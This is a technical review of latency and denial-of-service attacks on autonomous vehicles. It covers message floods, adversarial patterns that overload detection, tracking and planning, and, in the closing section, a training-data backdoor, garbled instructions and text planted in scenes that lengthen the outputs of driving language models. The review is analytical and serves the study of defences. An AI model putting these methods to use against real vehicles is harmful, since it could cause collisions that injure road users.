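In *Real-World Evaluation of Protocol-Compliant Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Tine, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) overloaded a commercial on-board unit, the device a car uses to exchange messages with other vehicles. On a closed track, a parked car broadcast its position and speed 10 times a second. A second car drove towards it at up to 25 mph (11 m/s), and its on-board unit was supposed to warn of a collision when impact was less than three seconds away.

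The researchers tried a flood of small packets, a flood of larger messages that resembled safety messages, and both together. Larger messages take longer to read, so the second flood also made each input take more work to process.

| Test | Average latency | Genuine messages processed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 35 ms | 99.2% | On time |
| Packet flood, two minutes | 156 ms | 89.0% | 0.9 s later |
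| Packet flood, five minutes | 400 ms | 12.4% | None |
| 500 larger messages a second | 105 ms | 67.3% | 2.1 s later |
| 1,000 larger messages a second | 180 ms | 41.5% | None |
| Packet flood plus 500 larger messages a second | 250 ms | 28.7% | None |
| Packet flood plus 1,000 larger messages a second | 420 ms | 10.2% | None |

At 11 m/s, a car warned three seconds before impact is about 33 m from the parked car. If the warning came 2.1 seconds later, the car would have travelled another 23 m, leaving about 10 m. That is roughly the distance it needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s² with no reaction time.

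Average latency was a poor guide to the harm. The flood of 500 messages a second had a lower average latency than the two-minute packet flood but delayed the warning more than twice as long. One reason is that the average includes only messages that the warning software processed. With 12.4% of messages getting through, a new one would arrive about every 0.8 seconds. Adding the average latency of 400 ms, the data could be 1.2 seconds old before the next update.

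Tine and colleagues attribute the delays to the unit's processor and queues. They write in their test description that the attack traffic used an ordinary network connection and not the safety radio channel, but in their abstract they write that it travelled over the radio link. They report one figure for each condition, so the variation between runs is unclear. The warning program only divided distance by speed. A neural network on the same processor would need much more computing time, but this experiment doesn't show how a flood would affect it.

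### Late messages through a roadside unit

A late warning leaves a driver less time to react, but a late message to an automated car can directly change how it drives. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* tested this with a real electric car on a 230 m lane. The car followed a simulated car and received the simulated car's position, speed and acceleration through a roadside unit.

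The researchers first flooded the real roadside equipment and measured delays of 100 to 2,000 ms. The number of attacking clients and the packet rate affected the delay much more than packet size did, which is consistent with a large fixed overhead per packet. For the driving trials, they added delays based on these measurements so they could repeat the same conditions with different controllers. They ran 13 attack scenarios with two cars in the line and 13 with three.

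The basic controller received only the leading car's current status and assumed that the leader would keep accelerating or braking at the same rate. If the newest message showed the leader accelerating, the follower would plan for more acceleration, even if the leader had since begun to brake. The follower's speed-tracking error rose by up to 93%, and seven trials in each set ended in a collision, mostly with delays above about one second. The collisions were virtual because the leader existed only in the simulator.

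In the other trials, the leader also sent its planned movements for the next 16 seconds, a method called intention sharing. A message that arrived two seconds late therefore still contained 14 seconds of usable plan. None of these trials ended in a collision, whether the controller ignored the messages' timestamps or used them to skip the part of the plan that had already passed. However, in some trials the controller that used timestamps more than doubled its acceleration and braking effort compared with driving without an attack.

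Sharing plans works only while the leader follows them. If the leader brakes suddenly for a child, its last plan is wrong, and the correction would also arrive late. In the trials, the follower also lacked sensor data it would normally have, because the car ahead was simulated. A radar that measured the gap directly might have prevented some of the basic controller's collisions.

### Floods in simulated traffic

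In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated a flood attack on connected cars that receive the state of traffic lights by radio. Each car could process 600 packets a second, and an attacker near the intersection sent 1,000. A receiver that discards the excess at random loses at least 40% of the genuine messages, in addition to any already lost in transmission.

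Ordinary congestion caused much of the message loss before the flooding attack began. As the share of connected cars rose from 10% to 90%, the share of traffic-light messages that arrived fell from 61% to 26%, and the attack reduced it to about 18%. The cars switched to a fallback after half a second without a valid message, or five missed messages in a row. If losses are independent, the chance that any given five messages are all lost is 22% at a delivery rate of 26% and 37% at 18%.

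The flood made cars 1.7 times as likely to run a red light if their fallback was to keep driving, but caused no significant increase if their fallback was a controlled stop. Bello and colleagues assumed that the cars relied on radio messages to decide whether to stop. A car that also read the lights with a camera would be less vulnerable. They also found fewer rear-end conflicts during the flood in traffic with aggressive drivers, because cars that ignored red lights no longer formed queues, so the attack would have seemed to improve safety if judged by that measure alone.

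In another simulation, flooding had almost no effect on crashes. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) compared nine groups of message attacks on a road network with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers. The flooding attackers sent 234,637 messages, about twice as many as in most other groups. There were 65 collisions during flooding, 66 without an attack, and 105 when attackers sent false reports of speed and motion.

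Those 234,637 messages amount to about 65 a second across the whole network, far below the 600 a second that Bello and colleagues assumed a single car could process. The attack therefore probably never overloaded any receiver. Gaber and colleagues also ran only one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so small differences in the number of collisions mean little.

### Losing three frames in four

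The channel that carries messages from other vehicles is easier to flood than a directly wired camera, which sends frames to the vehicle's computer at a fixed rate. An attacker generally needs access to the software to disrupt those frames. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) assumed such access and tested attacks on two small research vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3. The published measurements come from the Yahboom, which has the more powerful computer.

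A neural network on the vehicle used each camera frame to predict the point to steer towards. The camera delivered 30 frames a second, and the design allowed 33 ms for inference and 100 ms from image to motor. The simulated denial-of-service attacks either delayed frames in software or discarded a proportion of them. Each attack had 10 runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

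| Condition | Fall in frame rate | Rise in processing time | Steering deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | n/a | n/a | 0.018 |
| Delayed frames | 75.4% | 1,317% | 0.067 |
| Discarded frames | 74.8% | 25.3% | 0.083 |
| False steering commands | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.723 |

A 75% drop from 30 frames a second leaves one frame every 133 ms. Steering changed much less than it did when the researchers replaced the steering commands directly. The increases in processing time varied so much between runs that their 95% confidence intervals include zero (−1,104% to 3,738% for delayed frames), so they give little information about the typical delay.

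The steering result does not show that the vehicle stayed on the track, because Nguyen and colleagues compared each steering value with the average during normal driving and did not measure the vehicle's path. A vehicle that turned by the usual amount but too late could leave the track and still have a small steering deviation. The low speed of 1 to 2 m/s also limited the effect of any delay. At 2 m/s, a vehicle moves 27 cm in 133 ms, but at 30 m/s (108 km/h) it would move 4 m.

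The researchers also describe flooding the network with repeated requests to process the same frame, but they report measurements only for delayed and discarded frames. Discarding frames is close to what a keep-latest buffer would do under a fourfold overload, while a long queue would also delay the surviving frames. Nguyen and colleagues recommend limiting queue length and discarding the oldest frames first, but they did not test any defences.

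### Drone links and motor buses

Earlier drone experiments mostly flooded the communication link. Sharma, Vaddhiparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Meets UAVs*, attacked the Wi-Fi link between a ground station and a home-built quadcopter. During the floods, far fewer packets of MAVLink, a common drone control protocol, reached the drone. The researchers were collecting data to train an attack detector and did not measure the effect on flight. A later section covers an experiment that measured flight effects on a drone whose main controller ran inside a software container.

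A defence such as this detector can add to an overload. It counted MAVLink packets in windows of 0.1 seconds, and the most accurate model took 0.134 seconds to run on the drone's Raspberry Pi. If that model ran once per window, its utilisation would be 1.34, and it would fall further behind even without an attack. A simpler model took only 0.0005 seconds but was less accurate. On a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms, it scored 0.77 for the mixed flood, while the slower model scored 0.94. Running the slower model every half second would reduce its utilisation to 0.27 but delay detection.

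A Wi-Fi flood can have little effect. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), a flood aimed at a small wheeled robot made packet timing vary by 3 to 10 ms and caused 0.4% to 1.6% of packets to be lost. The robot normally received 50 speed commands a second, so it would miss fewer than one a second on average, which a slow robot could probably tolerate.

Inside a drone, a flood could target the cable that carries commands to the motors. Kim, Song and colleagues (2022), in *UAVCAN Dataset Description*, connected a device to this cable on a quadcopter and sent what they called a flooding attack using UAVCAN, the protocol for these commands. They report that the motors stopped throughout each 30-second attack. This is weak evidence about overload, because the false messages were commands to run the motors at zero power. The motors also stopped when the device sent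 these messages no faster than normal commands, so the content of the messages, not their number, was probably the cause.

### Where the attackers started

Several of these tests began with an attacker who had already overcome a major obstacle:

| Test | Vehicle and speed | Attacker's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Tine and colleagues | Car, up to 11 m/s | A nearby device able to send data to the car's on-board unit |
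| *Mitigating Degradation Attacks* | Car on a 230 m test lane | Privileged access to the roadside network |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small research vehicle, 1 to 2 m/s | Control over the vehicle's software |
| Sharma and colleagues | Quadcopter, no flight effects measured | The Wi-Fi network that the drone used |
| Kim and colleagues | Quadcopter | A device wired to the motor bus |

None of these studies flooded the neural network of a production car or commercial drone from outside. A commercial vehicle travels much faster than a small research vehicle, and it may have several sensors, much more processing power, and a driving computer that is separate from its external connections.

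The usefulness of flooding also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can send false commands to a drone's motors doesn't need flooding. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, replacing the steering commands changed the steering about 10 times as much as delaying frames did. Flooding is more useful to an attacker who can send data but can't forge commands. Digital signatures can stop a stranger from impersonating another car, but they don't stop an authorised device from sending too many valid messages. Checking each signature also takes processor time.

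## Can an ordinary-looking scene or message overload perception?

An attacker who can't send a vehicle extra data may still be able to make each camera frame take longer to process. Most such attacks add a pattern to the image that makes the detector report hundreds or thousands of objects that aren't there. The detector's neural network takes about as long as usual, but the stages after it take longer because they have to sort through the false objects. Attackers can do much the same with lidar scans and with sensor data that vehicles share.

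### How non-maximum suppression works

YOLOv5, a widely used detector, makes 25,200 guesses about where objects might be in an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Each guess has a box, a confidence score and a class, such as car or person. NMS reduces these guesses to one box per object:

1. Discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold, often 0.25. The boxes that remain are the candidates.
2. Sort the candidates by confidence.
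3. Keep the most confident candidate and compare it with each of the others. Delete any box of the same class that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common limit is 0.45.
4. Repeat step 3 with the most confident box left, until no candidates remain.

Suppose 100 candidates cover five cars, with 20 boxes on each car. The first round takes 99 comparisons and deletes 19 duplicates, the second takes 79, and all five rounds take 295. If none of the 100 boxes overlap, NMS deletes nothing, and every box needs a round of its own. For $n$ candidates, the total is then

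$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 4,950 for 100 candidates. Doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, called the worst case factorial, which would be vastly greater, but the comparisons in successive rounds add up and do not multiply.

On a graphics processor, common versions of NMS compare all the pairs first and delete duplicates afterwards, so overlapping boxes take time too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, found that with many candidates the time is roughly

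$$T = s\,(n^2 + nb)$$

where $b$ is the number of boxes left at the end and $s$ depends on the hardware. Since $b$ can't exceed $n$, the number of surviving boxes can at most double the time. The measured difference was smaller. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, the median attacked image took 200 ms when NMS deleted all but 550 boxes and 245 ms when it deleted none. A limit on how many boxes NMS passes on would therefore save little time in NMS itself.

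With few candidates, fixed overheads take up most of the time, so NMS normally adds little delay. An attacker has to add thousands of boxes before the squared term in the formula slows it noticeably.

### Thousands of false boxes

Phantom Sponges was the first attack to slow a complete detector in this way. Overload followed a year later. *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) introduced Groundswell. In all three studies, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its trained parameters. All three also tested the attack digitally, by running the detector on altered image files without a camera or vehicle.

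| Study | Detector | Graphics hardware | Normal time per image | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Quadro T1000 | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms |
| Chen and colleagues | YOLOv5s | Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Chen and colleagues | YOLOv5s | A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Xia and colleagues | YOLOv5s | RTX 3090 | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms |
| Xia and colleagues | YOLOv8s | RTX 3090 | 12.8 ms | 18.2 ms |
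| Xia and colleagues | YOLOv11s | RTX 3090 | 15.3 ms | 20.9 ms |

Groundswell raised the number of candidates in YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000, which in the worst case raises the number of comparisons from about 5,000 to 180 million. NMS took only 18 times as long (30.7 ms instead of 1.7 ms) because a graphics processor makes many comparisons in parallel and because most of the usual 1.7 ms is overhead.

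The two newer detectors slowed down much less. Only 6,400 candidates reached NMS in YOLOv8s and 7,500 in YOLOv11s. A third as many boxes need about a ninth as many comparisons. Only YOLOv5s took longer than the 33 ms between frames at 30 frames a second.

The strongest attacks also hide real objects. When Groundswell slowed YOLOv5s to 41.4 ms, the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found in the unaltered images. With a version designed to preserve real objects, the detector found 64% of them but took only 24.0 ms, within the 33 ms interval. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their strongest pattern also left 18% of the objects, and a weaker one that left 77% raised the total time by 45%. A vehicle that loses four-fifths of its detections is in danger even if the rest arrive on time, so these attacks do not test the effect of delay alone.

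An attacker can cause a backlog by altering only some frames. In the Overload tests, Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 images through the Jetson and measured an average of 23 ms per image when none were altered and 81 ms when a quarter were. At 30 frames a second, utilisation would rise from 0.69 to 2.4. By interpolation between those figures, altering about one frame in 20 would push it above 1.

A Phantom Sponges pattern made for YOLOv5s added no delay to YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but Shapira and colleagues slowed all three models with a single pattern made for all three. Monteuuis and colleagues later found in their EVADE tests that changes of hardware and model format also weakened several published attacks.

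The number of candidates also depends on lighting. When Xia and colleagues darkened the images by a fifth of the full brightness range, it fell from about 15,500 to 6,100, which would reduce the comparisons by more than 80%. Another pattern, which they designed to cope with changes in brightness, produced about 9,600 candidates in the same dark images. They suggest that an attacker could put Groundswell on a lens sticker or project it in front of the vehicle, but they tested neither method.

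### Projecting the pattern onto the street

In 2025, Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, tested DetStorm, an attack that uses a projector to shine patterns onto walls, signs, roads and parked cars. A camera beside the projector lets the attack adjust the pattern as the scene changes. The attacker needs to know the victim's detector in full but doesn't need to know which kind of NMS or tracker the victim uses.

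The researchers carried out 34 attacks on a self-driving test vehicle in residential and commercial areas. A person drove while the vehicle's camera recorded the scene. Later, with the vehicle parked, the researchers replayed the recordings through YOLOv5s, NMS and a tracker called SORT. The light and the camera were therefore real, but the delays never affected the driving.

| Graphics hardware | Normal latency | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
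|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.062 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 s | 0.175 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 s | 0.175 s | 0.56 s |

The normal figures come from a public set of driving images, not from the same streets, so the comparison is approximate, but the differences between processors are large. The car in the stopping-distance example, at 15 m/s with 40 m of view, could tolerate a total delay of 1.42 seconds. The average attack would exceed that limit on the RTX 2080 Ti, which the test vehicle carried, but would use about an eighth of it on the RTX 3080.

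These delays also depend heavily on the software around the detector. When Xia and colleagues ran a digital version of DetStorm against YOLOv5s on an RTX 3090, latency rose from 15.2 to only 41.1 ms. Their measurement left out the tracker, which accounted for 42% of the latency under attack in Muller and colleagues' tests, with NMS accounting for 41% and the detector's network for 17%. Leaving out the tracker doesn't account for the whole difference between the two results, because NMS alone took longer in Muller and colleagues' tests than the entire detector did in Xia and colleagues'.

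The attack works best where the projector can light up nearly all of the camera's view, so a wall that fills the view is ideal and an open road with a lot of sky is a poor setting. The number of false objects reached only 20% of its maximum when the attacker could light up 82% of the view, and half at 97%. The brightest part of the pattern also had to be about 81% brighter than its surroundings on average, which is easier to achieve at night. The street tests used distances of up to 8 m, which a car at 15 m/s covers in about half a second. Unless the pattern also works from further away, an attacker with a fixed projector would have little time, but could instead follow the victim in another vehicle. As with Phantom Sponges, a pattern made for one detector did not slow another, even when both were versions of YOLOv5 that differed only in size.

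Muller and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator with Autoware. A stopped vehicle blocked an intersection, and the simulated attacker projected a pattern onto it. Whenever the attack added at least 0.27 seconds of delay, the camera system failed to perceive the stopped vehicle. In clear weather, the lidar detected it at the last moment and the car braked at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. In rain, the lidar did not detect the vehicle, and the car hit it every time.

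A delay of 0.27 seconds would not normally hide a stationary vehicle altogether. Muller and colleagues say that camera perception froze, so the threshold probably reflects both how this set-up handled late results and how far the car travelled during the delay. Applying it to another vehicle would therefore be risky. On the RTX 3070 and 3080, the average attack delay in the street tests would not have reached 0.27 seconds, although the longest delays were about twice that.

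### Why false objects keep slowing the tracker

NMS starts afresh with each frame, but a tracker has to remember objects. For every new frame, a typical tracker does four things:

1. It predicts where each object it is following should be now. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines an object's estimated motion with new measurements.
2. It builds a cost table with a row for each track and a column for each new detection. With $M$ tracks and $N$ detections, the table has $M \times N$ entries, and each entry measures how badly a prediction and a detection match.
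3. It chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, can take time that grows with the cube of $M$ or $N$, whichever is larger.
4. It starts new tracks for detections that match nothing, and it deletes a track that has gone unmatched for a set number of frames, often 30.

With 10 tracked cars and 10 detections, the table has 100 entries. If an attacker adds 90 false detections to one frame, the table grows to 10 × 100 = 1,000 entries. If each false detection becomes a track and the attack continues, the next frame's table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries.

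The table grows further if the false objects appear in different places in each frame, because they match no existing tracks. Every frame then adds new tracks, while the old ones remain until the tracker deletes them. A cap on detections per frame slows this growth but does not stop it. With a cap of 40 detections and deletion after 30 unmatched frames, an attacker could build up about 40 × 30 = 1,200 tracks. The table would have 48,000 entries, compared with 1,600 if the same 40 objects had stayed in place. Many trackers reduce the problem by requiring a second detection before they confirm a track.

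A tracker can also stay slow after the attack stops. If it runs at 30 frames a second and keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, it drops the last false tracks one second later.

SlowTrack (2024) was the first attack to show that false objects could overload tracking as well as NMS. It was digital, and Muller and colleagues point out that it altered the entire image, including the sky, and needed a new pattern for each frame after the first. Those requirements make it hard to carry out on a road.

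The delay depends heavily on the tracker. When Muller and colleagues replaced SORT with StrongSORT++, which also compares what objects look like, DetStorm caused about nine times as much latency. Most of the increase came from extracting the appearance of each false object, not from matching. With OC-SORT, a faster design, latency was about 23% lower than with SORT.

### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors don't need NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to report each object only once. RT-DETR makes exactly 300 predictions per image, and its training assigns each object to a single prediction. Their running time doesn't depend on how many objects they report, so attacks on NMS don't slow them down.

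In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can still overload the tracker behind such a detector. They ran all three detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, using recorded images from the KITTI driving dataset. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The attack was digital, so a real attacker would need to alter the image between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. They made one fixed pattern for each detector and attack strength, and tested it on 593 frames that they had not used to make it.

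The experiments limited how far the pattern could change each colour value in a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested a limit of 8 levels, which is hard to see, and a limit of 32 levels as a stress test. The detector and tracker together had a deadline of 33 ms.

| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown, 8 levels | Deadlines missed | Slowdown, 32 levels | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
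| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 times | 0% | 13.54 times | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 times | 0% | 3.10 times | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 times | 0% | 5.09 times | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 times | 0% | 2.19 times | 78% |

The detectors' own running times stayed within 1% of normal throughout. The weaker attack caused no missed deadlines with these trackers, but under the stronger one the share of deadlines missed ranged from 0% to 100%. YOLOv10 fared worst, partly because the stronger pattern made it report 238 objects per frame, compared with 98 for YOLO26. Both normally report about six.

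RT-DETR slowed down least overall, although an attack can greatly increase its output. In another run at 8 levels, its detections rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame, and ByteTrack's time rose from 3.1 to 6.8 ms. Total time rose by only 22% because RT-DETR itself takes most of it. RT-DETR could still be a poor choice on a crowded road with a slower tracker.

A system that slows only slightly under attack may still have little time to spare. BoT-SORT, another tracker, first compares whole images to correct for the camera's own movement, which takes about 12 to 21 ms however many objects there are. The 8-level attack slowed the combination of YOLOv10 and BoT-SORT by only 14%, but the combination missed 12% of its deadlines. Most of those misses had little to do with the attack, since the combination already missed 7% at 4 levels, where latency was only 1% above normal.

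The 33 ms budget is generous because the measurements exclude preparing images and decoding the detector's output. A vehicle that also had to do that work within 33 ms would start to miss deadlines under a weaker attack. With YOLOv10 and OC-SORT, the 99th-percentile latency at 8 levels was 26 ms, so another 7 ms of work would make about one frame in a hundred late.

The tests also ran the detector and tracker one after the other. Many systems let the detector start on the next frame while the tracker handles the previous one. In those systems, a slower tracker doesn't reduce the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector, though each result still arrives later. Beyond that point, the tracker alone sets the frame rate, which can fall by nearly the same factor as the tracker slows.

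A simple filter that discards irrelevant object classes before tracking might remove many of these false detections, because many were chairs, umbrellas and dining tables. Gu and colleagues did not test an attack that produces only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which would get past such a filter.

### A limit between detector and tracker

TrackFlood also tests a defence, an admission cap between the detector and the tracker. The cap passes on only the detections with the highest confidence, up to a fixed number per frame. Another version divides the image into a grid and admits at most three detections from each region, which prevents an attacker from filling one part of the image with false objects. Both versions take negligible time.

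They tested it with ByteTrack against the 8-level attack:

| Detector | Limit | Slowdown under attack | Ordinary detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 1.08 times | 100% |
| RT-DETR | 40 per frame | 1.07 times | 97% |
| RT-DETR | 20 per frame | 1.06 times | 70% |
| RT-DETR | 10 per frame | 1.01 times | 42% |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 1.04 times | 33% |
| YOLO26 | None | 1.17 times | 100% |
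| YOLO26 | 15 per frame | 1.16 times | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 per frame | 1.10 times | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 per frame | 1.03 times | 67% |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 1.09 times | 88% |

With RT-DETR, the cap appears to do more harm than good, because the vehicle would lose 58% of its ordinary detections to remove a 7% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. The 32-level attack would have been a better test of a cap's benefits. Under that attack, YOLO26 reported 98 objects per frame, and a limit of 15 would have kept 83 of them out of the tracker without discarding any ordinary detections on average. A loose cap would therefore probably help most against the strongest floods, but Gu and colleagues did not test that case.

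The cap also doesn't distinguish real objects from false ones. An attacker who knows how it works could try to give false objects higher confidence than real ones, and the cap might then exclude a real pedestrian. Gu and colleagues counted how many detections remained in unaltered images but did not measure how accurately the system tracked real objects under attack. False tracks can still accumulate over several frames. TrackShield, a defence inside the tracker, addresses this by removing tracks that are probably false.

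### Lidar and data from other vehicles

Lidar detectors produce three-dimensional boxes, and many also use NMS. SlowLiDAR, a 2023 attack, slows these detectors by altering the point cloud the laser measures. Like SlowTrack, it was a digital attack.

An attacker can also exploit the sensor data that vehicles share. In cooperative perception, each car combines its own lidar data with data from nearby cars, which lets it detect, for example, a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. Full scans take up too much bandwidth, so many systems send features, the partly processed output of a neural network. The receiving car merges all the features, detects objects in the result and runs NMS.

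*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues) considers an attacker who controls one of the other cars and has full knowledge of the shared detection software. The attacker sends altered features that make the victim's detector produce many false boxes. Neither digital signatures nor a rate limit would stop this attack, because the attacking car is a legitimate participant and sends messages at the ordinary rate.

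Wang and colleagues replayed a public dataset on a real test vehicle's computer, which has an RTX 2080 Super. They did not drive the vehicle or send the messages by radio. For comparison, they adapted the approach of SlowTrack and SlowLiDAR to shared features.

| Detection software | No attack | Adapted earlier attacks | CP-FREEZER | CP-FREEZER on an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 s | 1.08 s | 2.98 s | 1.29 s |
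| CoAlign | 0.050 s | 2.36 s | 4.08 s | 1.73 s |
| V2VAM | 0.042 s | 0.30 s | 1.01 s | 0.48 s |
| Where2comm | 0.051 s | 0.07 s | 2.25 s | 1.04 s |

The paper's headline result, a slowdown of more than 90 times and over three seconds per frame, applies to CoAlign on the older processor. The other results are still severe. V2VAM had the shortest average delay on that processor, and a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 15 m during it.

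These delays are surprisingly long for the number of boxes. CP-FREEZER produced an average of about 340 to 1,600 candidates, far fewer than the 19,000 in the Groundswell test, and by default the software passes no more than 1,000 to NMS. A thousand boxes need at most about 500,000 comparisons, so if NMS caused nearly all of the three-second delay with AttFusion, each comparison took at least 6 microseconds. YOLOv5s handled about 180 million pairs in 31 ms, which is tens of thousands of times faster per pair. Comparing rotated 3D boxes is harder, but probably not by that much. The public research software that Wang and colleagues used may have a slow version of NMS, in which case a manufacturer could remove much of the delay by writing a faster one.

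The attacker also faces a timing problem. When preparing a message, the attacking car has only the victim's previous features and must estimate how the scene will have shifted by the time the message arrives. For Where2comm on the RTX 4090, the attack increased latency by 48 times with this estimate and by only 70% without it. Wang and colleagues report that preparing a message takes 50 ms per iteration on the test vehicle, and they use 10 steps per message. If each step is one iteration, a message takes half a second to prepare, during which a typical lidar completes five scans.

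ROBOSAC, an existing defence, made the delay worse. It looks for a malicious car by running perception repeatedly with data from different groups of vehicles and comparing the results. This restored most of the detection accuracy lost to the attack, but each repetition added more slow processing. With AttFusion on the RTX 4090, the latency increase grew from 81-fold to 778-fold, which would mean more than 10 seconds per frame.

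Cooperative perception has one advantage over a car's own camera, because the car can manage without it. Wang and colleagues expect a car to fall back on its own sensors if an attacker jams the radio link, although it would not see as far. The car could do the same when a shared result is late, if its own perception runs separately and the software abandons the late computation.

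## Can the planner be overloaded or frozen?

The false objects that slow a tracker can also reach the planner and delay planning. An attacker can instead make the planner stop the vehicle without delaying planning.

### Why planning time varies

Many planners generate candidate paths and check each one against the predicted positions of nearby objects. A planner that checks 200 candidates at 50 points in time against 10 objects does 100,000 checks. With 100 objects, it does a million. The work grows in proportion to the number of objects, which is less steep than in NMS.

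*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) reports that the amount of computation in an early Apollo planner is proportional to $n(M+N)$ for $n$ obstacles, $M$ candidate paths and $N$ candidate speed profiles. With 100 paths and 50 speed profiles, the planner does 150 evaluations per obstacle, whereas checking every combination would take 5,000. Planning took less than 100 ms on average with a computer of the time.

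Sampling-based planners build a route from random points and keep only those they can connect without a collision. When there are more objects, more points fail and each takes longer to check. If a fraction $p$ of the points falls in the gap that the vehicle must pass through, the planner needs $1/p$ points on average to find it, which is 100 points for a gap that takes up 1% of the space and 1,000 for one that takes up 0.1%. With the 1% gap, about one search in 100 needs more than 458 points. A few false objects that narrow the only gap could therefore delay this planner more than many false objects elsewhere.

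Other planners use optimisation, starting with a rough trajectory and adjusting it repeatedly until it satisfies every constraint, such as a minimum distance from each object. More objects make each adjustment a larger calculation and can require more adjustments. In simulations for *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), increasing the number of obstacles from two to six raised the average planning time by only 23%, from 23.2 to 28.5 ms. The longest run with two obstacles took 40.9 ms, so planning time varied more between runs than with the number of obstacles. The average levelled off at five and six obstacles, because obstacles add work mainly when they are close enough to constrain the trajectory.

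*COLA* reports a larger effect in Apollo, where heavy traffic multiplied prediction time by 1.5 and planning time by 1.8. Objects that didn't matter for safety had less effect here too, so an attacker would probably need false objects near the vehicle's path.

These measurements cover loads far below what an attack could create. The optimisation tests ended at six obstacles, while the strongest TrackFlood pattern made one detector report 238 objects per frame. Ordinary driving data also contains few crowded scenes. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) ran nearly 300,000 lidar scans through Apollo, which detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of them. Altering scans to produce more detections added up to 11.5 ms to the average detection time and caused more dropped frames. The missing frames made predictions of other vehicles' movements significantly less accurate, so a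 planner can finish on time and still rely on bad predictions.

Some learned planners do the same amount of work every time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model refines each output in exactly 10 steps, and it took 61.6 ± 6.2 ms over 620 runs. The camera, data transfer and motors added about 66 ms. Crowding the scene would not add steps, but an attacker could still delay the stages around the model or compete for its processor.

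### Planners that generate text

Other planners use language models that write out an answer or some reasoning. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token requires another pass through the network. The total time is roughly

$$T = T_0 + nt$$

where $T_0$ is the time needed to process the images and instruction, $n$ is the number of tokens and $t$ is the time per token. If $T_0$ is 0.2 seconds and $t$ is 25 ms, an answer of 20 tokens takes 0.7 seconds and one of 400 tokens takes 10.2 seconds. Generation ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a limit set by the operator.

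Researchers have lengthened this output in several ways. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tampered with the training data of two models that answer questions about driving scenes, pairing faint reflections in some images with long, irrelevant answers so that a similar reflection would later trigger a long answer. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) garbled the written instructions given to Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that produce both reasoning and a path. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) put readable text into road scenes, and *VidDoS* (2026) added a pattern to video, including driving footage.

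| Study | What the attacker changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training data | Answers about 30% longer on average |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, Alpamayo 1 | Written instruction | Reasoning at least doubled in 24.8% of cases |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 | Written instruction | Reasoning at least doubled in 10.2% of cases |
| Han and colleagues | Text added to images | Up to 6.96 times the latency |
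| Han and colleagues | Printed text in front of a real camera | Up to 4.74 times the latency |
| *VidDoS* | Pattern in video | Up to 205 times the tokens and over 15 times the latency |

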